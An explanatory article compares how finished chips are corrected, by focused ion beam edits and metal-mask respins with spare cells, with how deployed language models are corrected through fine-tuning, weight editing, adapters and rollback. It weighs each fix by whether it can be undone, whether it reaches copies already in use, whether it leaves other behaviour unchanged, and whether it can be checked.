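# Focused ion beam edits, metal-layer respins and the correction of deployed AI models

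## How chips and AI models are changed after they are finished

Engineers can correct a finished computer chip with a focused ion beam (FIB) edit or a metal-layer respin. In an FIB edit, an engineer cuts and adds wires on a single chip with a narrow beam of ions. In a metal-layer respin, the manufacturer makes new chips with the same transistors but different wiring. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also have to correct finished models. They can train a model further, change some of its internal numbers directly, or restore an earlier version.

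An AI model is much easier to correct than a chip in some respects, because it is a file rather than a physical object, but in other respects it is not. Seeing which is which requires knowing how each product is finished.

### From design to finished die

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the metal wires that connect them. Designers think in terms of logic gates, small groups of transistors that each compute something simple. For example, an AND gate turns its output on only when both of its inputs are on.

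Modern designs have too many gates to draw by hand. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the usual route. Engineers write a description of the chip's behaviour in a specialised language and test it in simulation. Once the team freezes the description, any change has to go through a formal procedure called an engineering change order (ECO), with fresh checks. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of gates and their connections, then places each gate on the chip and routes the wires. Final checks confirm, among other things, that every signal arrives in time and that the connections in the layout exactly match the netlist.

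The team then sends the manufacturer a file with the shapes on every layer of the chip. This step is called tape-out because the file was once sent on magnetic tape. The file is used to make masks, which are patterned plates that each print one layer. A full mask set covers every layer.

Printing a layer works somewhat like making photographs from a negative. *From Sand to Silicon*, which Kelton (2012) wrote for Intel, describes how the manufacturer coats a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive liquid and shines ultraviolet light through the mask. The coating becomes soluble where the light falls, and a chemical washes those parts away. The remaining coating shields the silicon underneath while the manufacturer etches the exposed areas or implants atoms in them. According to *Lithography principles* by ASML, which builds the printing machines, the machine moves the wafer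 slightly after each copy and prints another. One mask therefore gives the same pattern to every chip on that wafer and on the wafers that follow.

*The CMOS Fabrication Flow*, an introductory guide, divides chip manufacture into a phase that builds the transistors and a later phase that connects them. The first phase produces the base layers and the second produces the metal layers. Wong and colleagues count about 10 metal layers in a cheap phone chip and 19 in a high-performance AI processor. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers in all, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The lowest metal layers join transistors within a gate, the middle ones join gates to each other, and the thick ones at the top carry power and the clock signal that keeps the chip in step. Because the wiring sits above the transistors and has its own masks, a designer can change it without changing the transistors,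 provided the chip already contains the gates the new wiring needs.

When the last layer is done, the manufacturer tests the chips on the wafer, cuts it into pieces called dies, and packages the ones that passed. Wong and colleagues put the wait between tape-out and the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks in one passage, and fabrication at three to four months in another. A team may therefore first see a design mistake in silicon months after sending off the file.

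A hypothetical chip controls an electric heater. One of its AND gates should turn the heater on only when the thermostat calls for heat and the temperature is below a safety limit, but the engineer who wrote the chip's description named the wrong signal. The gate's second input comes from a wire that shows whether the power is on. Because the power is always on when the heater is running, the heater works but never cuts out at the limit.

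The later steps may all miss this mistake. The layout matches the netlist, and the netlist matches the description. Kelton explains that a tester at the factory feeds patterns into every chip and compares the response with the expected answer. This finds chips that a speck of dust has ruined. But if the expected answers come from the same mistaken design, every heater chip passes, because each one matches that design and has the same strip of metal in the wrong place.

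The manufacturer can rewire individual chips with an ion beam, mostly to test a correction. It can also revise the masks and make new chips, which carry a new revision number, called a stepping. Sometimes a change to the firmware, the built-in software that runs on a chip, can work around a fault without changing the silicon.

### From training to a served model

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. Training sets these weights, so the model has no netlist that someone wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pre-training does this over weeks or months, using an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training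 then refines the result with selected examples and rewards for good answers.

Most leading developers publish little about these stages. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models. The larger model has about 32 billion weights. Pre-training and two shorter stages that strengthened skills such as mathematics and handling long documents took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors. Post-training took about nine more days. The model was first trained to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones.

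Ettinger and colleagues saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, many times during training. They released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished models. A deployed model is also a checkpoint, one that the developer has chosen to make available to users.

An AI model rarely goes into service alone. Developers surround it with instructions, filters that block harmful requests or answers, and tools such as web search. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. Usually the model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send requests to it over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download and keep its weights.

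A developer that hosts its own model can swap checkpoints without its users doing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 7 October and 24 November 2026. After each update, a program that requests the same name gets answers from different weights.

### Ways to change a model

In a hypothetical example of an AI model's fault, a user asks when the last ferry leaves a certain island, and the model answers 22:00. The correct time is 21:00.

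An engineer with a faulty chip can look up the gate in the netlist and see which wire is wrong. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models* explains that programmers can correct ordinary software directly in its source code, but the developers of a language model do not know which of its billions of weights to adjust when it makes a mistake. The available methods for correcting models differ largely in how they get around this problem.

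Retraining starts over from the beginning or from an early checkpoint, with better data, and can change every weight. Fine-tuning continues training the finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions about the ferry with the correct time. In weight editing, a developer estimates which weights matter for the wrong answer and changes only those, by a calculated amount.

An adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones that alter the model's behaviour. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) sorts methods partly by where the change is located, which affects how it can be undone. A developer can recover the original model by removing a separate module, but must restore a full checkpoint if the change is embedded in the model's own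 layers.

That restoration is a rollback, in which the developer replaces the model in service with an earlier checkpoint. It works very well for a fault that a recent update introduced. It may not correct the ferry time, because if the wrong time was in the pre-training data, the earlier checkpoints probably give it too.

The developer can also leave the weights alone and instead add the ferry times to the instructions that accompany every request, connect the model to a current timetable, or use a filter to block the wrong answer. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something between these options and changing the weights. Training produces a short prefix that goes in front of every input and steers the model towards safer behaviour. For LLaMA-2, the prefix has 0.003% as many parameters as the model. The paper tests the method on toxic language,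 bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Those are broad tendencies, so the results give little indication of whether a prefix would correct a single fact such as a ferry time.

### Four questions about a fix

Someone who calls a correction "reversible" may mean that it can be undone, that it reaches copies already in use, that it leaves everything else unchanged, or that people can check whether it worked. A fix can have any of these properties without the others.

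The manufacturer of the heater chip can restore the old design file in a moment, but this doesn't change the chips it has already made. If the revised wiring turns out to be worse, the manufacturer has to make another batch. A developer that has kept the old checkpoint can restore the model's weights exactly.

Restoring a model's old weights may not be enough to undo an update. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, requires a rollback to restore the matching data definitions and calibration as well, because the model file alone does not reproduce the earlier service. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a longer list for AI agents, which act through other software and may keep a memory between tasks. The list includes tool versions, settings and, if the update altered the agent's memory, a snapshot of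 that memory. Both works specify what a rollback should include and do not report the results of actual rollbacks, but their shared point is hard to dispute. Customers may also depend on the provider to keep the old version available. OpenAI eventually shuts down older models (*Deprecations*, 2026), and customers who preferred one can then no longer return to it.

A respin does not fix the heaters already in people's homes. An ion beam edit fixes only the chip under the beam, and *Reap What You Sow* (Chang, Markov and Bertacco, 2008) describes the method as too slow for mass production. A firmware update might fix the heaters if they can receive one and if the firmware can switch them off without going through the faulty gate.

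When a developer corrects a model on its own servers, the next person to ask the same question can get the corrected answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, so a corrected version helps only the people who choose to download it.

Moving one wire on the heater chip leaves the other gates unchanged, but it may still have side effects. The correct temperature signal might start on the far side of the chip, and long wires add delay, a problem that Chang and colleagues discuss for repairs that have to connect to distant gates. The netlist shows which gates depend on the new wire, so the engineers know where to check for side effects.

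There is no such list for the model. The same weights contribute to many answers, so an edit about the ferry could also change what the model says about bus times. Researchers call the absence of such damage locality. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) tests for it by comparing the original model *f* with the edited model *f\**. For every question *q* in a set of unrelated questions, *f\**(*q*) should equal *f*(*q*), and any difference counts as a violation. It can be hard to tell which questions are unrelated. Whether a visitor can finish dinner at 21:30 and still get home that night seems to be a question about restaurants, but its answer ought to change after the ferry edit. Someone has to choose the questions in the set, and that choice affects the score.

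**Can engineers check that the fix worked?** A two-input AND gate has only four input combinations, so an engineer can try them all. For larger parts of a chip, Wong and colleagues describe software that proves mathematically that a stated property holds for all possible inputs, for example that the heater is never on above the limit. These proofs are impractical for some large designs, where engineers use simulation instead, and they cover only the properties that someone thought to state. Engineers would probably have prevented this fault if someone had stated the heater property before tape-out.

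Tests of the ferry answer cover only a sample of possible questions, so a model can pass on a hundred phrasings and still fail on another. In the knowledge-editing paper, "reliability" means whether the edited model gives the new answer to the question that the edit targeted, and "generality" means whether it also does so when the question is worded differently, such as "When is the last boat back?" The problem is wider than edits, since according to the safety report, test results before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. Rollback is easier to check because the developer can compare the restored file with the saved one number by number. A match confirms that the old model is back, including any faults it had.

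Even a fix that did well on all four counts would not undo the harm already done. Correcting the chip does not repair a wall that the heater scorched, and the travellers who trusted the 22:00 answer have already spent their night on the quay. *Phorecaster365* notes that planners may have acted on a bad sales forecast before the rollback, so the operator should publish a correction that identifies the affected versions and any follow-up they require. Agents can cause harm more directly, because an agent may itself have sent a payment or deleted a file. Some of these actions can be remedied, for example by a second payment in the other direction. For actions that have no remedy, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying them before an update goes live and putting them under stricter controls.

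## Rewiring a single chip with a focused ion beam

To repair the heater chip, an engineer has to disconnect one input of an AND gate from the power-on signal and connect it to the temperature signal instead. A focused ion beam tool can make both changes on a finished chip. It aims a beam of electrically charged atoms, called ions, at a spot less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Most tools use gallium ions. The ions knock atoms out of whatever they hit, so sweeping the beam across a wire for long enough cuts it.

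The same beam can add a wire. The engineer lets in a gas whose molecules contain tungsten or platinum, and the beam breaks them apart at the surface, so metal builds up where the beam lands. Other gases deposit an insulator or speed up the milling. In *Intro to Focused Ion Beam (FIB) Chip Circuit Edit*, a set of slides from the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries, Kang, Herschbein and colleagues (2016) call the tool "a whole Fab in a box" (a fab is a chip factory). They trace the idea to a circuit board repair in which a technician scratched out an unwanted copper track and soldered in a yellow wire.

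Most of the wires on a chip, unlike those on a circuit board, lie under glass and other wires. Akerson (2023), in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, describes an operator who uncovers the buried circuit, changes it and reseals the surface. The operator has to know when the beam has reached the right wire. The ions knock both atoms and electrons out of the chip, and a detector turns the electrons into an image. Metals give off many more electrons than glass does. Akerson explains that the signal therefore jumps when the beam breaks through glass to a wire, and drops when the beam has cut all the way through the wire.

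### The first cuts and the i486

In *The focused ion beam as an integrated circuit restructuring tool*, Melngailis, Musil and colleagues (1986) tried the method on aluminium test wires that crossed at two levels, separated by 0.65 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) of glass. To join two crossing wires, they milled a hole through the upper wire to the lower one, then kept milling a smaller area at the bottom. Metal from the lower wire settled on the sides of the hole and connected the two levels. A hole 1.5 micrometres wide took 86 seconds and gave a connection with a resistance of only 0.4 ohms.

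Cutting was slower. A cut 1.2 micrometres wide took 15 minutes, and its resistance was too high for the team's meter to measure. The narrowest cut, 0.1 micrometres wide, took three minutes but conducted again at half a volt. Under an electron microscope, the team saw small balls of material, presumably aluminium, bridging the gap. Melngailis and colleagues expected better machines to shorten these times by a factor of 100 or more. They recommended the method for jobs that need only a few changes.

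Three years later, at the Spring COMDEX trade show in April 1989, Andy Grove, who ran Intel, demonstrated the company's new i486 processor starting up several operating systems. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* (Livengood, Tan and colleagues, 2011) reports that engineers had used an ion beam to edit every one of the handful of processors on stage, cutting one wire in the second metal layer and depositing a long strip of tungsten. The chips would not have worked without the edit.

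Intel's own engineers wrote this account 22 years after the event, but it is specific about the edit and is hardly favorable to the original design.

Livengood and colleagues credit two later advances with making edits smaller and more versatile. One was etching with the help of reactive gases, and the other was depositing insulators, which lets a new wire cross an old one without touching it.

Chips were once packaged face up, with their wiring just under a thin protective coating. In the later flip-chip packages the chip sits face down, so an engineer who opens the package sees only the blank back of the silicon. *FIB technology keeps pace with process and packaging developments*, an article by Antoniou from the late 1990s, compares editing such a chip to brain surgery through the patient's feet. Antoniou, who worked for the ion beam toolmaker Micrion, recalls that flip-chip editing almost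 vanished for a time. According to Livengood and colleagues, the first tool designed for editing from the back arrived in 1996. It included an infrared microscope, because infrared light passes through silicon.

### An edit from the back, step by step

Kang and colleagues show an edit to a latch, a small circuit that stores a single bit. The edit disconnects the latch's input from its normal signal and ties it to the supply voltage, which holds the input at 1. Engineers might do this to find out whether a fault then disappears. The slides show the main stages in pictures, and Antoniou describes the steps in between.

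**Thinning the silicon.** The engineer takes the lid off the package and polishes the back of the chip. The silicon may be half a millimetre thick or more, and the target is on the far side. Kang and colleagues report that the chip bows by more than 100 micrometres once the lid is off, because the chip and the board under it expand by different amounts when they warm up. Grinding the back flat could break into the circuit in one place while leaving thick silicon in another. The GlobalFoundries team therefore measured the thickness across the whole chip and adjusted the shape of the next round of milling to match, until about 10 micrometres remained.

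Operators can also remove most of the silicon only above the target. Antoniou describes flooding the area with xenon difluoride, a gas that etches silicon, so that the beam mills hundreds of times faster. A trench 100 by 200 micrometres across and 230 micrometres deep took about 20 minutes.

The back of a chip has no visible features, so the engineer uses the layout file from the original design to find the target. The infrared microscope shows alignment marks through the silicon, and software matches them to the layout to calculate where any wire is and how deep it lies. In Antoniou's tool, a laser-guided stage then moved the chip into position with an accuracy of 0.25 micrometres.

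The engineer first coats the floor of the trench with a thin oxide layer to protect the silicon from the gases used later. The beam then opens small holes at the points to be cut or connected. For the latch, the beam cuts the contacts that carry the old signal between the first and second metal layers. The new connection needs one hole at the latch's input and another at a wire that carries the supply voltage.

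Silicon conducts well enough to cause a short circuit, so the engineer fills the connection holes with insulator and reopens them through the middle, leaving an insulating lining. The engineer then fills the lined holes with metal, joins them with a metal strip across the surface, and covers the cut with more insulator.

To test the edit, the engineer puts the chip back into a working package or onto a test bench and checks whether the latch now behaves as if its input were always 1.

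The same edit would achieve nothing on the heater chip, because the faulty input already receives a permanent 1 from the power-on signal. Tying the input to ground would give it a permanent 0. If the heater then stayed off, the engineer would know that this gate controls it. The actual repair needs a new wire to the temperature signal, and its difficulty depends on how far away that signal is and what lies in between.

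Sometimes a different edit achieves the same result more easily. One customer in Kang and colleagues' slides wanted to remove a pair of unnecessary inverters, gates that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, by cutting wires in the second and third metal layers. Those layers are hard to reach from the back of the chip, so Kang and colleagues suggest milling away the inverters' transistors instead. More generally, an engineer can delete a small piece of logic this way and then connect its input directly to its output.

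Other faults need work from both sides. *["On Wafer" Design Validation Through Complementary Dual-Side Circuit Editing using FIB](#)* is one such case.

The chip in that 2004 paper drew too much current because one of its driver circuits was faulty. The proposed correction required two changes, and the engineers reached one site through the wiring on the front and the other through the silicon on the back.

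### Time, cost and success rate

Kang and colleagues say a focused ion beam edit takes one to two weeks from concept to first working parts, compared with up to three months for new masks and a factory run. Sood, in *Spotlight on Tutorials* (2021), likewise says that a single error in an advanced processor can cause a delay of several months. The two figures are not independent, because Sood is describing a tutorial by Steven Herschbein, who also worked on Kang and colleagues' slides.

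Companies that sell edits quote more dramatic numbers. According to EAG Laboratories' *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), an edit takes hours and costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while the alternative takes six to eight weeks and costs $5 million to $10 million. The hours probably cover only the work on the chip, whereas Kang and colleagues count from the concept. An edit saves the millions only if the team would otherwise have paid for a trial run in the factory. A product with a wiring fault still needs new masks after a successful edit.

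The cost per chip also hardly falls with volume, because each chip needs its own time under the beam. Kang and colleagues write of a "limited number of hand-built prototype devices", and EAG Laboratories offers to repeat a proven edit on hundreds of chips. At $500 per chip, 200 chips would cost $100,000, which a company might pay to keep its customers' engineers working, but a million heater chips would cost $500 million.

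Neither GlobalFoundries' slides nor EAG Laboratories' note gives a success rate. Akerson, whose employer Thermo Fisher Scientific sells the tools, warns that even experts don't have a 100% success rate. EAG Laboratories stresses the operator's experience, particularly in judging when the beam has gone deep enough. Without published rates, it is hard to estimate how many chips a team will ruin before it gets a working one.

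### Testing a fix before buying masks

An edited chip is most useful as a preview of the next version. *An Introduction to the FIB (Focused Ion Beam)* (2025), a conference tutorial, says that for many basic revisions the edited chips work essentially as the updated product will, weeks or months before it exists. Software developers can start working with them while the factory makes the new chips. Kang and colleagues give another reason to edit first, which is to check whether the chip has other faults. A second fault may stay hidden until the team fixes the first. If the heater chip also misread its temperature sensor, the engineers might notice only after connecting the sensor to the gate.

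An edit does not ensure that the team will need only one more factory run, although EAG Laboratories says it does. The test covers only the faults that show up on the edited chip, and the new masks may route the wire differently from the engineer's strip of tungsten.

The strip also conducts much less well than a factory-made wire. The gas that supplies the metal leaves carbon in it, and DiBattista, Silverman and Mulholland (2023), in *Laser-Based Copper Deposition for Semiconductor Debug Applications*, report that the resulting tungsten or platinum often has 10 to 100 times the resistance of the pure metal. Since even pure tungsten conducts less well than copper, on their figures a deposited tungsten wire would have roughly 30 to 340 times the resistance of a pure copper wire of the same size.

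A signal takes longer to travel along a wire with high resistance. This would not matter for the heater, which has plenty of time to respond to temperature changes, but it could matter a great deal for a fast processor. If an edited processor gives correct answers at low speed but fails at full speed, the correction may still be sound, because the tungsten could be delaying the signal. An edit is therefore better evidence about a chip's logic than about its timing. DiBattista and colleagues propose using a laser to deposit copper instead, which would reduce the delay.

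Durability is also a concern. Gallium from the beam lodges in the new metal and the insulator beside it, and Lewis, Moran and colleagues (2021) say in *Developing Higher Quality Conductors and Insulators to Enable Fieldable FIB edits* that this raises doubts about performance and reliability. They tested beams of xenon, oxygen, argon and nitrogen, with the eventual goal of making edits good enough for equipment in the field. An edited chip that works for a month on a laboratory bench is adequate as a prototype, but a heater manufacturer would want to know that the chip will still switch the heater off at the safety limit after ten years.

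### What an engineer can undo

An engineer can reverse the effect of some edits on the chip's logic by bridging a cut with new metal or cutting a wire that an earlier edit added. The signals then follow their original paths, but the chip is still physically changed, because a bridge has more resistance than the metal it replaces and each pass of the beam can leave more gallium behind.

Other steps are permanent. The tool can deposit metal and insulator, but it cannot rebuild a transistor that the beam has milled away or replace silicon removed from the back of the chip. In practice, engineers return to the old design by using an unedited chip from the same batch. That chip serves much the same purpose as a developer's saved model checkpoint, but it is available only if the factory made a spare.

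### Smaller features and power wiring on the back

Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre), with smaller numbers for more tightly packed circuits. Livengood and colleagues expected engineers to need holes about 70 nanometres wide for the 22-nanometre generation and less than 40 for the 11-nanometre one. In 2020, the smallest hole EAG Laboratories could offer was 100 nanometres wide and up to 20 times as deep.

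EAG Laboratories nevertheless reports successful edits on 7-nanometre chips. Its engineers open a large area first, then smaller windows inside it, where they make the cuts and connections. EAG says this works only where they can find a spot with enough clearance, so a fault in a crowded part of the chip may be impossible to fix this way.

Stopping at the right depth becomes harder too. Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh (2016), in *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit*, explain why. The engineer decides when to stop by watching the image, and each point in the image needs a certain number of ions to be clear. Suppose that every dimension shrinks by a factor α, which was about 0.7 from one generation to the next:

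- Each point covers α² of its former area, about half, so the same number of ions digs 1/α² times as deep, about twice.
- The metal layer is also thinner by the factor α.
- As a share of the layer's thickness, the beam therefore digs 1/α³ times as deep for each clear image, which is about three times.

If taking one clear image removed 5% of a wire's thickness in one chip generation, it would remove about 15% in the next and more than 40% in the one after that. In the fourth generation, the wire would be gone before the engineer had seen it clearly. Greenzweig and colleagues at Intel judged in 2016 that the problem had reached the limit of what was feasible.

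Beams of other ions might yield more electrons for each atom removed. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that neon beams have cut trenches only 14 nanometres wide, with no more damage to nearby circuits than gallium causes. Researchers measured that damage by changes in the timing of a test circuit. However, neon can form gas bubbles and create defects far below the surface.

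Backside power delivery creates a different obstacle in the newest chips. Manufacturers used to run power and signals through the same metal layers above the transistors, which left the back of the chip clear. They are now moving the power wiring to the back, where engineers had learned to reach the circuits. All the leading manufacturers plan to offer backside power delivery at 2 nanometres and below, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. Intel already combines it with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel carrying it. By June 2026 an improved version of that process was in risk production, an early stage of manufacture, as Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* reports.

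In *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* in 2023, Chuan Zhang of Nvidia summarised an industry roadmap and expected power wiring on the back of the chip to be the greatest challenge yet for circuit editing. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains that the metal obstructs the ion beam and blocks the infrared light engineers need to see their target.

Engineers have made more visible progress on finding faults in chips with backside power than on editing them. Intel's designers hid errors in a test chip of this kind, and the company's *With PowerVia, Intel Achieves a Chipmaking Breakthrough* (2023) reports that the engineers checking the chip found them. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure for locating faults in such chips. Neither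 source reports a repair. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes a way to strip through the power wiring to reach the transistors, but the method is meant for examining failed chips, which do not have to run afterwards.

An engineer can also reach the wiring from the front of the chip, where most high-performance chips have more than 10 metal layers and much of the local wiring is at the very bottom. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) uses simulation and the chip's built-in test structures to choose where to dig holes. The holes are for reading signals with an electron beam, but an engineer editing the chip would have to get past the same layers.

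Thermo Fisher Scientific is marketing a new editing tool for gate-all-around chips with buried power wiring, though its webinar announcement includes no results. Circuit editing is still being taught, and Herschbein, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the introductory tutorial at the field's main failure-analysis conference in October 2026. If the beam cannot reach a faulty wire, the team has to pay for new masks before it can test the correction in silicon.

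## Revised metal masks and the cost of a respin

An ion beam corrects one chip at a time, so a company needs new masks to correct every chip it makes from then on. In a metal-only respin, it revises some of the wiring masks and keeps the old transistor masks, so any extra gates the correction needs must already be on the chip.

### Gates placed in advance

Designers prepare for a metal-layer respin by scattering spare cells over the chip before tape-out. A spare cell is an ordinary gate that the circuit doesn't yet use. Baas explains in the lecture handout *Spare Gates* that designers connect it to the power supply but tie its inputs to a permanent 0 or 1 until someone needs it. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2008 that spares could make up as much as 1% of the cells in a modern processor. They took up little extra room, because 30–70% of a circuit's area was empty anyway.

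Designers do not know before tape-out where the faults will be, so they have to guess which spare gates to provide and where. Chang and colleagues compared the options on ten circuits and found that the most useful types for their size were inverters, NAND gates and NOR gates, from which engineers can build any logic function. NAND and NOR give the opposite outputs to AND and OR. Control logic would need fewer spares than arithmetic circuits, because many control signals differ only slightly and a single gate can often turn one into another.

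To compare locations, they rebuilt small groups of gates from nearby spares and measured how much the repair slowed the circuit. Spares placed singly on an even grid, before the software placed the other gates, added 37% less delay than spares put into the gaps left afterwards. Crowded regions have few gaps, so the spares placed afterwards tended to be far from the repair. About 4% of the cells in the test circuits were spares, and a processor with only 1% would probably need longer wires.

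An ordinary spare can only be one kind of gate. Wadhwa and Gupta (2015), in *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells*, recommend instead filling the gaps with blocks of unconnected transistors, which new wiring can turn into whichever gate the correction needs. These fillers also leak no current when unused, whereas ordinary spares leak a little. Wadhwa and Gupta, who worked for the chipmaker NXP, put the difference at about 110 milliwatts on a chip with 44,500 spares. Chang, Jiang and Chang (2013), in *ECO Optimization Using Metal-Configurable Gate-Array Spare Cells*, also object to ordinary spares for their fixed functions and leakage.

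Fillers have drawbacks too. Using one may require a new mask for the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the lowest metal. Shah (2014), in *Advanced Synthesis ECOs with Gate Array Fillers*, built a design of about 12,000 gates from fillers. It took up 75% more area and used 60% more power in operation than the same design in standard gates, although Shah expected a fuller library of cells to cut these penalties to 35% and 30%.

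### Adding one missing inverter

Suppose the temperature signal near the heater chip's AND gate is on when the heater is too hot. The gate needs a signal that is on when the temperature is safe, so the repair requires an inverter that the original design lacks. Shah's thesis, a project for the chipmaker Nordic Semiconductor, describes how a team can make such a change after tape-out.

The engineers first write the change as an edited netlist or a short list of commands. For the heater chip, they disconnect the gate's second input from the power-on signal, connect the too-hot signal to an inverter, and connect the inverter's output to that second input.

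When a fault affects many gates, a small correction can be hard to find. *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis* (2026) reviews software that derives such patches automatically. One method searches for the smallest set of existing signals from which new gates could compute the right output. Another prioritizes signals that are physically easy to reach. These aims can conflict. If the heater chip also controls a green lamp that is on whenever the temperature is safe, the repair could use the lamp's signal and would need no inverter. But if that signal is on the far side of the chip, an inverter next to the gate may be the better repair.

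Design software then compares the old and new netlists and checks whether the chip has suitable spares. If it doesn't, the team has to change the patch or give up on a metal-only repair. An engineer who has run out of spare inverters could join the two inputs of a spare NAND gate, which then outputs the opposite of the signal it receives. The spare should also be close to the fault because long wires add delay. For this reason, Chang and colleagues considered only gates within 40 micrometres. Any gate that the correction makes redundant becomes a spare for the next correction.

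Once the software has routed the new wires, the team uses equivalence checking to make sure that the revised circuit is the intended one. Wong and colleagues explain that this is a mathematical proof that two versions of a design give the same output for every possible input. Here one version is the corrected description of the heater's behaviour, and the other is the netlist with the spare inverter wired in. With two signals there are only four cases to compare:

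| Thermostat calls for heat | Too hot | Faulty chip | Corrected description | Revised netlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Off | Off | Off |
| No | Yes | Off | Off | Off |
| Yes | No | On | On | On |
| Yes | Yes | On | Off | Off |

A circuit with 100 inputs has more combinations than any computer could try, so the software has to reason about the logic instead.

The original fault would have passed equivalence checking, because the description itself was wrong. The check catches mistakes in carrying out a correction, but the team still has to confirm that it chose the right correction, for example by trying it on a chip edited with an ion beam.

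The proof also does not cover speed. In *Implementation of Metal ECO using Mask Programmable Cell for Hold Timing Violations*, Shah and Lakhani (2025) follow a metal-only change by analyzing signal timing, checking the manufacturing rules, and comparing the new layout with the old one to confirm that the changes are correct. In their example, some signals arrived too early, and they turned fillers into gates that delay the signals, which reduced the number of failing points from 32 to 2.

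### Counting the masks

Each metal layer has its own mask, and so does each layer of vias, the vertical plugs that connect one metal layer to the next. If new wires use every layer from the lowest metal up to the *k*th, the team must replace *k* metal masks and *k* − 1 via masks, or 2*k* − 1 in all. With six metal layers, the heater chip would have 11 of these masks.

In a good routing, the spare inverter is next to the AND gate, and the too-hot signal has a stretch of wire in the first metal layer nearby. A gap in the first layer cuts off the power-on signal, and a short strip in the same layer joins the inverter to the gate. A strip in the second layer, with a via at each end, carries the too-hot signal over the wires in between. The team needs three new masks.

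In a poor routing, the nearest free inverter is several blocks away and the lower layers are full, so the new wires have to run on the fourth and fifth layers. To get there, they need a via between each pair of adjacent layers and a small metal pad on every layer they pass through, so the team needs nine new masks for the same inverter.

Removing the whole disconnected branch of the power-on wire can add to the number of masks that change, because it alters every layer the branch runs through. *Mask-Cost-Aware ECO Routing* (Chien, Peng and colleagues, 2014) describes software that leaves disconnected wires in place where it can, reuses parts of them for new connections, and makes the necessary cuts in layers that have to change anyway. It also avoids removing whole vias. A via is a plug with a metal cap above and below it, so removing all of it can change three masks, while removing only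 the plug changes one.

They tried the software on three changes to industrial chips with six metal layers, and compared it with a commercial routing tool that was free to use any layer:

| Connections to route | Masks changed by the new software | Masks changed by the commercial tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 68 | 9 | 11 |

The commercial tool had no setting for minimising masks, so its counts are for layouts made without trying to save them. Forbidding it to use the extra layers did not help, because its layouts then broke manufacturing rules in all three cases. In the largest case, neither program's layout was ready to manufacture, as the new software's still broke the rules in 104 places and the commercial tool's in 588.

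### What the masks cost

Lee and Shin (2014), in *Efficient and Low-Cost Metal Revision Techniques for Post Silicon Repair*, estimate that a full mask set costs millions of dollars and a metal revision tens of thousands. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) gives lower prices for the older processes and much higher ones for the newest. The table shows both sets of estimates and factory times from Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. That article predates volume production with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print finer patterns.

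| Process generation | Full mask set (2014 source) | Full mask set (2022 source) | Factory time for all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | close to $3 million | hundreds of thousands of dollars | not given |
| 32 nm | about $6 million | not given | not given |
| 28 nm | not given | over $1 million | about 40 days |
| 14/10 nm | not given | not given | about 60 days |
| 7 nm | not given | over $10 million | 80–85 days |
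| 3 nm | not given | around $40 million | not given |

The two price columns may differ because masks get cheaper as a process matures, and the 65-nanometre process was old by 2022. In 2026, Wong and colleagues put the cost of an advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars, in line with the later estimates.

The figure of tens of thousands of dollars for a metal revision looks too low. Chang and colleagues count 20 to 40 masks in a set, so the masks in a $3 million set average $75,000 to $150,000 each. Tens of thousands of dollars would buy about one mask at most, and even the good routing for the heater chip needs three. Masks for metal layers cost less than average because their features were larger than those of the transistors, but probably not so much less that three would cost only tens of thousands.

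Reed (2016), writing for the chip vendor Tekmos, gives a smaller saving in *Gate Array Architectures* for a 180-nanometre process with 24 masks. Rewiring three or four metal layers takes six to eight new masks and cuts the mask bill by 66–75%. The same share of masks stays unchanged, so Reed seems to assume that every mask costs the same.

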